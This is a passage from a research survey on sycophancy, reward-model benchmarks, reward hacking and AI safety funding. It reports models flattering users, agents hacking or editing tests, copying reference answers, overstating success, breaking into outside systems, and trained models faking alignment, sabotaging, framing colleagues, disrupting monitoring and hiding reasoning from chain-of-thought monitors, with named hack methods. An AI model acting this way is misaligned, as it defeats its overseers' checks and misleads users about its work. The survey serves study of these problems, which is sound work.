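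OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to consider blocking launches over problems with a model's personality or honesty.

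### Flattery in 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted, because agreeing with a correct statement is not flattery. They wrote 3,298 test messages and used an AI grader, which matched human labels on about 92% of a checked sample.

Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when that person was not the current user. Long neutral text slightly lowered inappropriate agreement. These results fit OpenAI's remark that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases.

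A common explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it when they compare answers. The Meta team found only weak support for this in three public collections of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from five countries. Much of the preference was also for agreement that was appropriate. But on moral or personal claims that the grader considered invalid, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

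In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training to find where sycophancy originates. Models trained only to predict text already accepted wrong claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim influenced them more than an unreliable source's. These models mostly kept their answers when a user objected to them. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often than the model it came from. This includes versions whose further training consisted only of imitating demonstrations, so preference comparisons cannot be the sole cause. The models had only about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest current models may behave differently.

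### Testing reward models

Developers can use RewardBench 2 to check whether a reward model is sound before training an assistant on it. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six subjects. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. A prompt might ask for an answer without the letter "u". The "ties" subject uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the model does not score one right answer much higher than another.

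The highest score in the 2025 paper was 84.1%, from a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Malik and colleagues also tested general language models as judges:

| Subject | Best reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |

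High scores may overstate how well reward models judge answers. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the benchmark's answers for superficial differences and found that apologetic refusals were a nearly perfect sign of the right answer in the safety subject. A reward model could therefore do well on many safety questions by recognising an apology. Length and formatting were similar clues in other subjects.

The benchmark scores predict how well a reward model works in best-of-*n* selection better than they predict how well it works in reinforcement learning. Over 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-*n* selection among 16 answers. In reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, they were only a rough guide. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good assistants if they came from the same family as the assistant. Some with higher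 scores but a different origin hardly improved the assistant.

Later work found more serious mismatches. *R-Align* (2026) trained two assistants, each with a different reward model, although the two models had done about equally well on benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but one assistant kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains part of the problem. Benchmarks count all wrong rankings equally, although some do no harm in training or even help. A measure that weights errors by their harm usually predicted the results of training better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

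A benchmark may also test the wrong preferences. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that scores on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained assistants' results, while scores on its own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) reports that reward models may avoid some stereotypes while reinforcing others, which an overall bias score can hide.

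### Answers that people cannot check

All these tests assume that someone knows the right answer. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold model leaves out another source of error, the difference between the labels people give and what they want. In work by Christiano and colleagues, a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, because that was enough to convince the people watching. A wrong mathematical proof or a faulty program could also win a comparison by looking right, and more comparisons from the same judges would not help.

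The most developed response is to have AI systems help judge the work. In recursive reward modelling, proposed in 2018, people train assistants on tasks they can judge, then use those assistants to evaluate harder work. Gao and colleagues describe RLHF as a first step towards it, though they note theoretical limits. Scaling up supervision this way was also an aim of *Constitutional AI*. Ouyang and colleagues cite an early application to summaries of whole books, which people cannot easily judge directly.

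In the RewardBench 2 mathematics results, a general language model recognised correct answers more often than any dedicated reward model near the top of the ranking, which is modestly encouraging. But people had checked all of these answers, so the test cannot show whether an AI judge is reliable on problems that are too hard for people. In programming and some mathematics, developers can use automatic tests instead of judges, although models may learn to exploit the tests.

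### People who disagree

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. When the team trained reward models on judgements from four fifths of the contractors, the models predicted those contractors' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining contractors' preferences with 69.6% accuracy. The models therefore generalised to new contractors, but a single score still has to average over people who want different things. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and Ouyang and colleagues write that no system can suit everyone's preferences at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* makes the same point about the default personality of ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week at the time.

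Community Alignment is the most direct attempt to include a broader range of people. Its annotators, in five countries, chose among four answers at a time. They showed only a very slight preference for agreeable answers, which suggests that the choice of annotators and the way they judge answers make a real difference to the results. But a broader sample's preferences still have to be reduced to one score unless the assistant responds differently to different users.

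Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that can follow the preferences of a particular group, but reward models are not yet good at this. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 of them on preferences that differ between people, and the best picked the right answer from a pair 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise found that current reward models perform far below what is possible with full knowledge of a user's preferences. Even successful personalisation could make models more likely to agree when they should not, as the profiles in the Meta experiment did. To avoid this, a developer would have to adapt the style of an answer to the user without changing the facts.

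### Safety research or product development?

RLHF came largely from safety researchers, and InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team. But RLHF can also be seen as an advance in capability and commerce. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that it made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did, with less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. They recommended it to developers as a better investment than larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had. They told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The finished model followed most harmful instructions.

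Researchers have continued to use reward models to improve capability. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a reward model of 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by about 3%. The smaller reward model had encouraged longer answers, so in this case making the reward harder to exploit also made the assistant more capable.

The argument for counting RLHF as safety research is that developers are more likely to adopt a method if it also improves their product. Ouyang and colleagues argue that developers might never adopt a method with a high alignment tax, and they valued the chance to test alignment methods on real customers. Developers now also use RLHF to train models to refuse harmful requests. These benefits, however, depend on what developers choose to reward. The evidence from 2022 is much stronger for usefulness than for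 safety. The two can also conflict, as they did when users in the trial liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw.

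## Agents that exploit the rewards they are trained on

For some tasks, developers don't need a reward model that predicts what people would prefer. A program can run a model's code against tests, or compare its answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and reward correct results. Since 2024, developers have increasingly used such checkable rewards to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI says its o-series models learn through this kind of trial and error to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes.

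Checkable rewards, such as tests, seemed harder to exploit than learned ones, but agents may still be able to exploit them. A test does not give an answer a higher score for being long, confident or flattering, and because it is not learned from examples, it avoids the errors that reward models make under distribution shift. However, it covers only the cases its author thought of, and an agent that can edit files may be able to change it.

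### Passing the tests without solving the task

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that sorts any list of numbers. The reward is 1 if the function passes all three of these tests, and 0 otherwise:

| Input | Expected output |
|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 9, 4 | 4, 9 |
| 5 | 5 |

A real solution compares the numbers and rearranges them. Another program could have a special rule for each of the first two test inputs and return every other list unchanged. It would pass all three tests and earn the full reward, but if a user entered 8, 6, it would return 8, 6.

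Extra tests hidden from the model would catch this program, but not every trick. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained models on programming problems that allowed three more general tricks, none of which requires knowing what the tests contain. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything a test compares it with, stop early with the code that signals success, or change the settings of the testing tool.

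Reinforcement learning can make a model regularly use a trick that it first used only occasionally. Many training algorithms compare the reward for each attempt with the average for the same problem. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a hard problem, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Two of seven honest attempts succeed, and the other three attempts use a trick and all succeed. The average reward is 0.5, so each trick scores 0.5 above average, while the honest attempts average about 0.29, which is 0.21 below. Training therefore makes the trick more likely and honest attempts, on balance, less likely.

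An agent can earn a reward on an impossible task only by cheating. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes experiments in which four leading models worked on a sorting task under various kinds of pressure. When the task was impossible, the agents often hacked the tests, even when their instructions prohibited it, and often acknowledged that they were doing so.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

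The tests in the sorting example are a proxy, a stand-in for the developer's true goal of a function that works. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy is guaranteed to be safe. Write *J*₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under the true reward function, and *J*₂(π) for its total under the proxy. The two functions are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

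*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

In that case, moving from π′ to π improves the proxy score but makes the true result worse. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable, and improving the proxy score never makes the true result worse.

Their example is also a cleaning robot, whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable if the robot always cleans a given room or never does.

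That guarantee no longer holds if the robot can act at random. A policy of always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy of cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten scores 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The theorem generalises this. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The set of policies must also contain an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. Under these conditions, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. So no useful simplification of the true reward can ignore some details and still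 always be safe to optimise.

The reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum:

*J*(π) = sum over *s* and *a* of *R*(*s*, *a*) × *F*(*s*, *a*)

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *F*(*s*, *a*) is how often the policy is expected to do so, with later occasions counting for less. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of *R*(*s*, *a*) × *F*(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some small change in these frequencies raises one total and lowers the other, such as cleaning the attic slightly less often and the kitchen much more often.

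Limiting the robot to a finite list of policies helps, but considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not, because those policies also include an open set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the result for finite lists and corrects its condition to require that the policies differ from one another in more than one direction. But reinforcement learning adjusts probabilities continuously instead of choosing from a finite list. A language model has too few parameters to make every possible small change to its policy, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, but similar trades can easily arise.

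Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. Under it, a dishwashing reward is hackable because a robot could neglect the dishes and solve climate change instead, although no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a milder definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if fully optimising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that almost any imperfect proxy could go wrong, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

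### Counting the cheating

In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reported frequent reward hacking by leading models, especially OpenAI's o3. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces METR's figures for what happened when the prompt discouraged it:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
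| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The round figures suggest that each prompt was run about 20 times. If so, chance could explain most of the differences. Still, the instructions clearly did not solve the problem.

In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a software engineer later repeated one of METR's tasks. The task is to speed up a script that trains a model while keeping the trained parameters close to those of a reference copy. An agent can cheat by copying the reference parameters and skipping the training. o3 cheated in all ten runs, and an explicit ban on copying made no difference. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to three. When the engineer rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, the cheating returned.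 An AI judge decided what counted as cheating, and the engineer had checked it on only a few examples.

Newer models still cheat. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concludes that on hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. According to Rogero's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. The article also reports that the software company Cursor checked 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. An AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

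Agents also cheat in ordinary use, outside benchmarks. The research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe cases.

It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero describes three comparisons. Two found that more capable models generally do cheat more, each with one family of models as an exception, and the third found the opposite. The methods models use to cheat have become more elaborate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and METR's investigators concluded that the agents did so mainly to understand how their test was scored, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

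### Eleven hours or 270

Cheating also makes capability hard to measure. METR usually measures it by the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

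The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which three succeed honestly, three fail and four involve cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those four attempts are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. None of these rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

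METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had to approve the report before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

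The bad code and unreliable benchmarks that reward hacking produces are mainly obstacles to capability work. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. They gave a model knowledge of several hacks, either in its prompt or through further training on invented documents that described them. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those hacks worked, taken from Anthropic's own production training, and tested it in unrelated situations.

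*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* summarises the result as strong and consistent misalignment across all the evaluations. The model faked agreement with its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and committed sabotage. Rogero adds that some of the sabotage targeted safety research.

Anthropic has not released the model or the training tasks, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly. Golechha and colleagues instead rebuilt it with four open models, about 70,000 invented documents and a set of competitive programming problems. They used the six original tests of misbehaviour but graded them more strictly, because the original grading sometimes counted confused answers as malicious. For comparison, they trained the same models with the hacks disabled.

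When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack in most of the settings tried. When the knowledge came only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not. These are the results for the Olmo models trained on documents:

| Model and run | Misbehaviour, average of six tests | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
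|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misbehaviour is in one test, framing a colleague, which accounts for about 85% of the average in the first row. The comparison model for Olmo 7B had also drifted towards misbehaviour, so Olmo 7B's increase is less certain than Olmo 32B's. Training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, had already made two of the four models worse, which Anthropic did not find. In another experiment that combined documents and prompts, the largest model misbehaved significantly less after learning to hack.

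Hacking can therefore lead to other misbehaviour in some models, but it does not always do so. The open models may have been too small, or the programming problems too narrow, to reproduce Anthropic's result. Both experiments also gave the models the idea of hacking in advance, so neither shows how often the whole process would occur without that help.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports more alarming behaviour from a model, Hacker-Opus, which researchers deliberately trained to reward hack. In simulations it attacked outside computer systems, in one case after describing them as real, and stole credentials while looking for an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack. This is good evidence that the training caused the attacks, although developers would not normally train a model to hack on purpose.

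### Closing loopholes and grading the method

The most direct remedy is to make the tests harder to exploit by hiding them, stopping the agent from editing them and cutting off its access to published answers. Sources Rogero reviews generally agree that this reduces hacking, but each barrier blocks only the exploits someone has anticipated. When the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a website for sharing code, its agents tried other commands to get around the block.

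Developers can also penalise the hacks they detect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tested penalties and other training changes on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, which could overwrite the tests in one environment and was partly rewarded for flattery in another. The best change made the model perform about as well as one trained where hacking was impossible. However, a model this small probably finds simpler hacks than a leading model does, and a penalty only works on hacks that the detector flags.

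Written grading criteria are meant to cover what tests leave out. An AI judge reads the work and decides whether it satisfies a rule such as "solve the task as intended and leave the tests alone". The engineer who repeated METR's task used a criterion of this kind only to measure cheating, and it detected copying that the task's scoring program had accepted. If training rewarded a model for satisfying the judge, the judge would become another learned proxy that the model could exploit. Combining criteria with tests should still help, because a hack would have to get past both.

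### Changing the instructions

Telling a model not to cheat has become somewhat more effective since o3, but not reliably. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of one of Anthropic's system cards, gives results for tasks that no honest method could complete:

| Model | Coding, no instruction | Coding, told not to hack | Computer use, no instruction | Computer use, told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
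| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The instruction helped the newer model considerably, but Opus 4.6 hacked more often on the computer tasks when told not to.

In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The aim is to stop the hacking from spreading into other misbehaviour, not to prevent the hacking itself. Researchers do not yet understand well why this works. The usual guess is that a model that hacks after being told not to is learning to disobey, whereas one that hacks with permission is only following an instruction.

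It was one of three remedies that worked in Anthropic's experiment, along with preventing the hacks and adding safety training on a wide range of tasks. The range of tasks seems to matter, because ordinary training on human preferences removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A model trained that way could look safer than it was.

Golechha and colleagues could not clearly confirm the benefit of inoculation. They trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the prompt, and it learned to hack with all of them, fastest when the prompt encouraged hacking. Models with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of framing colleagues and disrupting monitoring. The study is weak evidence against the method because it used one small model and settings that produced little misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that common remedies can leave the misbehaviour in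 place but hidden until something in the context triggers it. Anthropic's researchers recommend inoculation only as one layer of defence.

### Reading the chain of thought

Developers can also look for hacking in a model's written reasoning. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, the reasoning contained an explicit rationale for the hack in 72% of cases, so a monitor that reads it could catch many of them. In the rest, the monitor would have to rely on the model's actions. Golechha and colleagues saw some models work on an honest solution throughout their reasoning and then submit a hack. This happened more often when training penalised drift from the original model, although they tested the effect in only a few runs.

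Including the monitor's verdict in the reward can teach a model to conceal its reasoning while it continues to hack, as Baker and colleagues found in 2025. METR credits OpenAI for deciding not to train against the chain of thought. METR was also somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because a company that notices and reports such behaviour would probably notice worse. It says it might become more worried if a later model seemed to cheat much less, because that model might have either stopped cheating or learned to avoid detection. Before release, testers cannot tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

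## Papers, people, money and computing power

The research described so far is a small part of all AI research, but nobody knows exactly how small. Estimates of safety's share of published papers range from under 1% to more than 8%, mainly because the people who made them counted different things. Staff, money and computing power are harder to measure, since AI companies do much of the work and publish few figures about it.

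### Eight clusters of papers

Toner and Acharya selected eight clusters, or groups of papers, from 42 candidates. The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers. Each candidate needed a keyword such as "adversarial example" in at least 5% of its papers, and at least half of its papers had to be about AI. In the last step, they dropped five clusters in which less than 40% of a sample of papers seemed relevant.

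| Field | Papers | Estimated relevant papers | Growth | Where authors worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | 5,600 | Almost no papers before 2014, rapid growth from about 2017 | United States first, China growing fast |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | 4,200 | Rapid in the second half of the 2010s | United States first, European Union close behind, China far behind |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | 2,500 to 2,900 | Steadier, with more papers from the early 2010s | United States, then European Union, then China |

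The third column is the size of each cluster multiplied by the share of sampled papers that Toner and Acharya judged relevant. The figure for reward learning is a range because their main text and appendix give different shares for two of its clusters.

For comparison, Toner and Acharya counted all the clusters in which most papers were about AI. They found nearly 2,000, containing more than 1.9 million papers. The eight safety clusters held about 0.8% as many papers, so they wrote that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research.

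This figure could be too high or too low. Some papers in the eight clusters have little to do with safety, and many safety papers are probably in other clusters. The five clusters dropped in the last step would have added only about 530 relevant papers. The keyword search may have missed more. It left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the phrase throughout machine learning, so the count may omit much of the research on how models perform in new hospitals or with new cameras. Even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is not counted. It belongs to a cluster of 1,268 papers on the future of AI, which Toner and Acharya excluded because most of it is not technical.

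The 0.8% is also an average over many years, including years when two of the three fields hardly existed, so the three fields' share of new papers was probably higher by 2021.

### Why 1%, 2% and 8% are not a trend

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at the same Georgetown centre, trained a classifier to find safety papers in a much larger collection. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research.

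In 2026, another team used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), based on titles and abstracts. The model labelled 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

| Estimate | Papers covered | What counts as safety | How it identifies safety papers | Share |
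|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | All venues, up to about 2021 | Robustness, interpretability and reward learning | Citations, keywords and human reading | Under 1% |
| ETO | Articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018 to 2023 | Anything commonly linked to AI safety or security | Trained classifier | About 2% |
| Conference count | Three conferences, 2019 to 2026 | Misalignment and risks from the most advanced models | Language model | 0.3% to 8.3% |

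Most of the apparent growth in safety research across these figures, from under 1% to 2% and then to 8%, could come from the change of definition. ETO uses such a broad definition that an earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, lists algorithmic fairness and gender bias among its themes. The conference count treats fairness, explainable AI and general reliability separately from safety.

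The conference count's definition also seems to exclude much of the earlier work on robustness. It includes only nine safety papers from 2019 across all three conferences, yet *Obfuscated Gradients* had examined nine defences against adversarial examples from ICLR alone the year before. The language model must have put most such papers in another category. Under ETO's definition, the 2019 share would have been much higher than 0.3%, and the rise since then less steep.

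Trends within each series are more informative. ETO found that the number of safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, but safety's share was about 2% in both editions because the rest of AI research was growing too. At the conferences, the share rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, just after ETO's data ends, so both findings could be right. The growth in the conference series is very recent, with 999 of its 2,328 papers (43%) dating from 2026. Some of it may be due to authors describing similar work as safety research more often than they used to, which a model that reads only titles and abstracts could not detect.

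Adversarial robustness was the largest topic in the conference count from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023. Over all years, the count includes 657 papers on interpretability and 298 on adversarial robustness. It has separate categories for testing models with hostile prompts (286 papers) and building safeguards (199). If these belong to robustness, that field has 783 papers and is still the largest.

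### What companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to a single category. The table compares its counts with the two above that can be divided by field.

| Count | Robustness | Interpretability | Reward learning and human feedback |
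|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya's clusters | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Safety papers at three conferences | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Safety papers from three companies | 13% | 24% | 39% |

The first row adds up to 100% because Toner and Acharya looked only for papers in these three fields. In the second row, the last column combines papers on alignment training and on scalable oversight, the nearest match to reward learning.

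The companies published 31 papers on human feedback and only 10 on robustness. Delaney and colleagues examined three incentives that could influence such choices: a good reputation, compliance with regulation and a more useful product. Learning from human feedback makes a product more useful, and it makes a chatbot less likely to embarrass its developer by being offensive. The companies had published no papers on safety problems that arise when several AI systems interact, and only one on deliberately building misaligned models to study. Delaney and colleagues expected little more work on either topic unless governments, universities or philanthropists paid for it.

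Robustness research may also be larger than it looks, because a company might not want to publish details of its defences that attackers could use. Publishing interpretability research seldom carries that risk. Delaney and colleagues mention other reasons for keeping safety work private, such as protecting a commercial advantage when a method also makes models more capable, or avoiding the effort of writing a paper.

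Capability work probably stays private even more often. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found that safety and reliability made up 16% of generative AI papers from five companies and 12% of those from six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety's share of the companies' research effort could be much lower than 16%, because none of the leading developers publishes most of its work on making language models more capable, as a reader's comment on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* points out. For example, if a hypothetical company published half its safety work and a tenth of its capability work, safety could be 16% of its papers but less than 4% of its research. Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that fewer AI papers came out in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind.

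Changes over time are difficult to interpret for the same reason. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) had a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, the opposite of what the companies' reputations would suggest. But Finke had collected Anthropic's posts only from its main research page, not from its separate alignment blog. He also suggested that Anthropic's capability teams might just have begun publicizing more of their work.

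Even complete publication records would not settle how to count work that serves both safety and capability, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Removing alignment training from the conference count would lower safety's overall share from 4.2% to 3.4%. Counting by topic can also understate safety's share. It does not count *CLIP* as safety work, although the model's varied training data improved robustness to natural distribution shift more than most methods designed for that purpose.

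### Counting researchers

The most detailed count of people, from September 2025, lists 68 active organisations with about 620 full-time researchers and other staff in technical AI safety. About 490 more people worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. A 2022 estimate by the same person put the number of technical workers at about 300, so that number roughly doubled in three years.

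The count includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These are estimates from websites and online searches, and one research organisation appears in the list twice. Dividing the total among the three fields is even less reliable. Organisations labelled "interpretability" account for 122 people, but that includes all 40 at Anthropic, which also works on jailbreaks and reward hacking. There is no separate label for robustness.

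The total covers only people at organisations known for safety work, so it leaves out many academics who study the same problems under another name. Readers of the count pointed this out, and the conference data supports them. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text the team could retrieve had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder on the team's list. The search will have missed some links, but most of the authors probably work outside the organisations that such a headcount covers. Many of them may spend only part of their time on safety. The figure of 620 is therefore best read as the approximate size of the specialised part of the field in 2025.

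### Grants and data centres

Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 conference papers, far more than the Long-Term Future Fund (10) or the Future of Life Institute (8). These counts don't measure how much each funder paid, because a small grant counts as much as a large one.

Public funding is easier to trace. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, began in 2025 and announced its first grants in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives a total of more than £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 each. The institute sets the maximum at £1 million per project. Some of the money is private, including $7.5 million (£5.6 million) from OpenAI. Other supporters include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's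 cloud business and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. OpenAI describes the fund as one of the largest so far for independent alignment research.

Companies are spending far more on the buildings, chips and equipment that AI uses. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports the capital spending that the four companies planned after their first-quarter results. £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, so the planned $725 billion is about 20,000 times as large.

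That ratio compares one grant programme with an industry's construction budget, so it greatly exaggerates the gap between safety and capability research. The data centres also run online shops, advertising and ordinary business software. Much of their AI capacity serves customers instead of research, and some of it runs safety experiments. The buildings will last for many years, while a grant pays for a project once. The £27 million also leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams, which is probably much more.

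A rough upper estimate of safety spending makes the comparison fairer. If each of the 620 technical safety workers cost $1 million a year, including computing, the total would be $620 million, or less than 0.1% of the capital spending. Ten times as much would still be under 1%. This supports the conclusion that the industry could afford to do far more safety research than it does. The comparison doesn't show what share of research spending goes to safety, or how much extra money would achieve. Some of the work needs little equipment. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve interpretability methods without the largest models, which makes the subject suitable for universities.

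### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Safety researchers who need large models depend on the companies that own the chips. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling future AI systems smarter than people, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune that the team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever never received anything close to that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. According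 to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

Most of the sources told Kahn that the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. But one said the team had lacked computing power from the start. All spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It later denied promising the computing power to this particular team and described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety.

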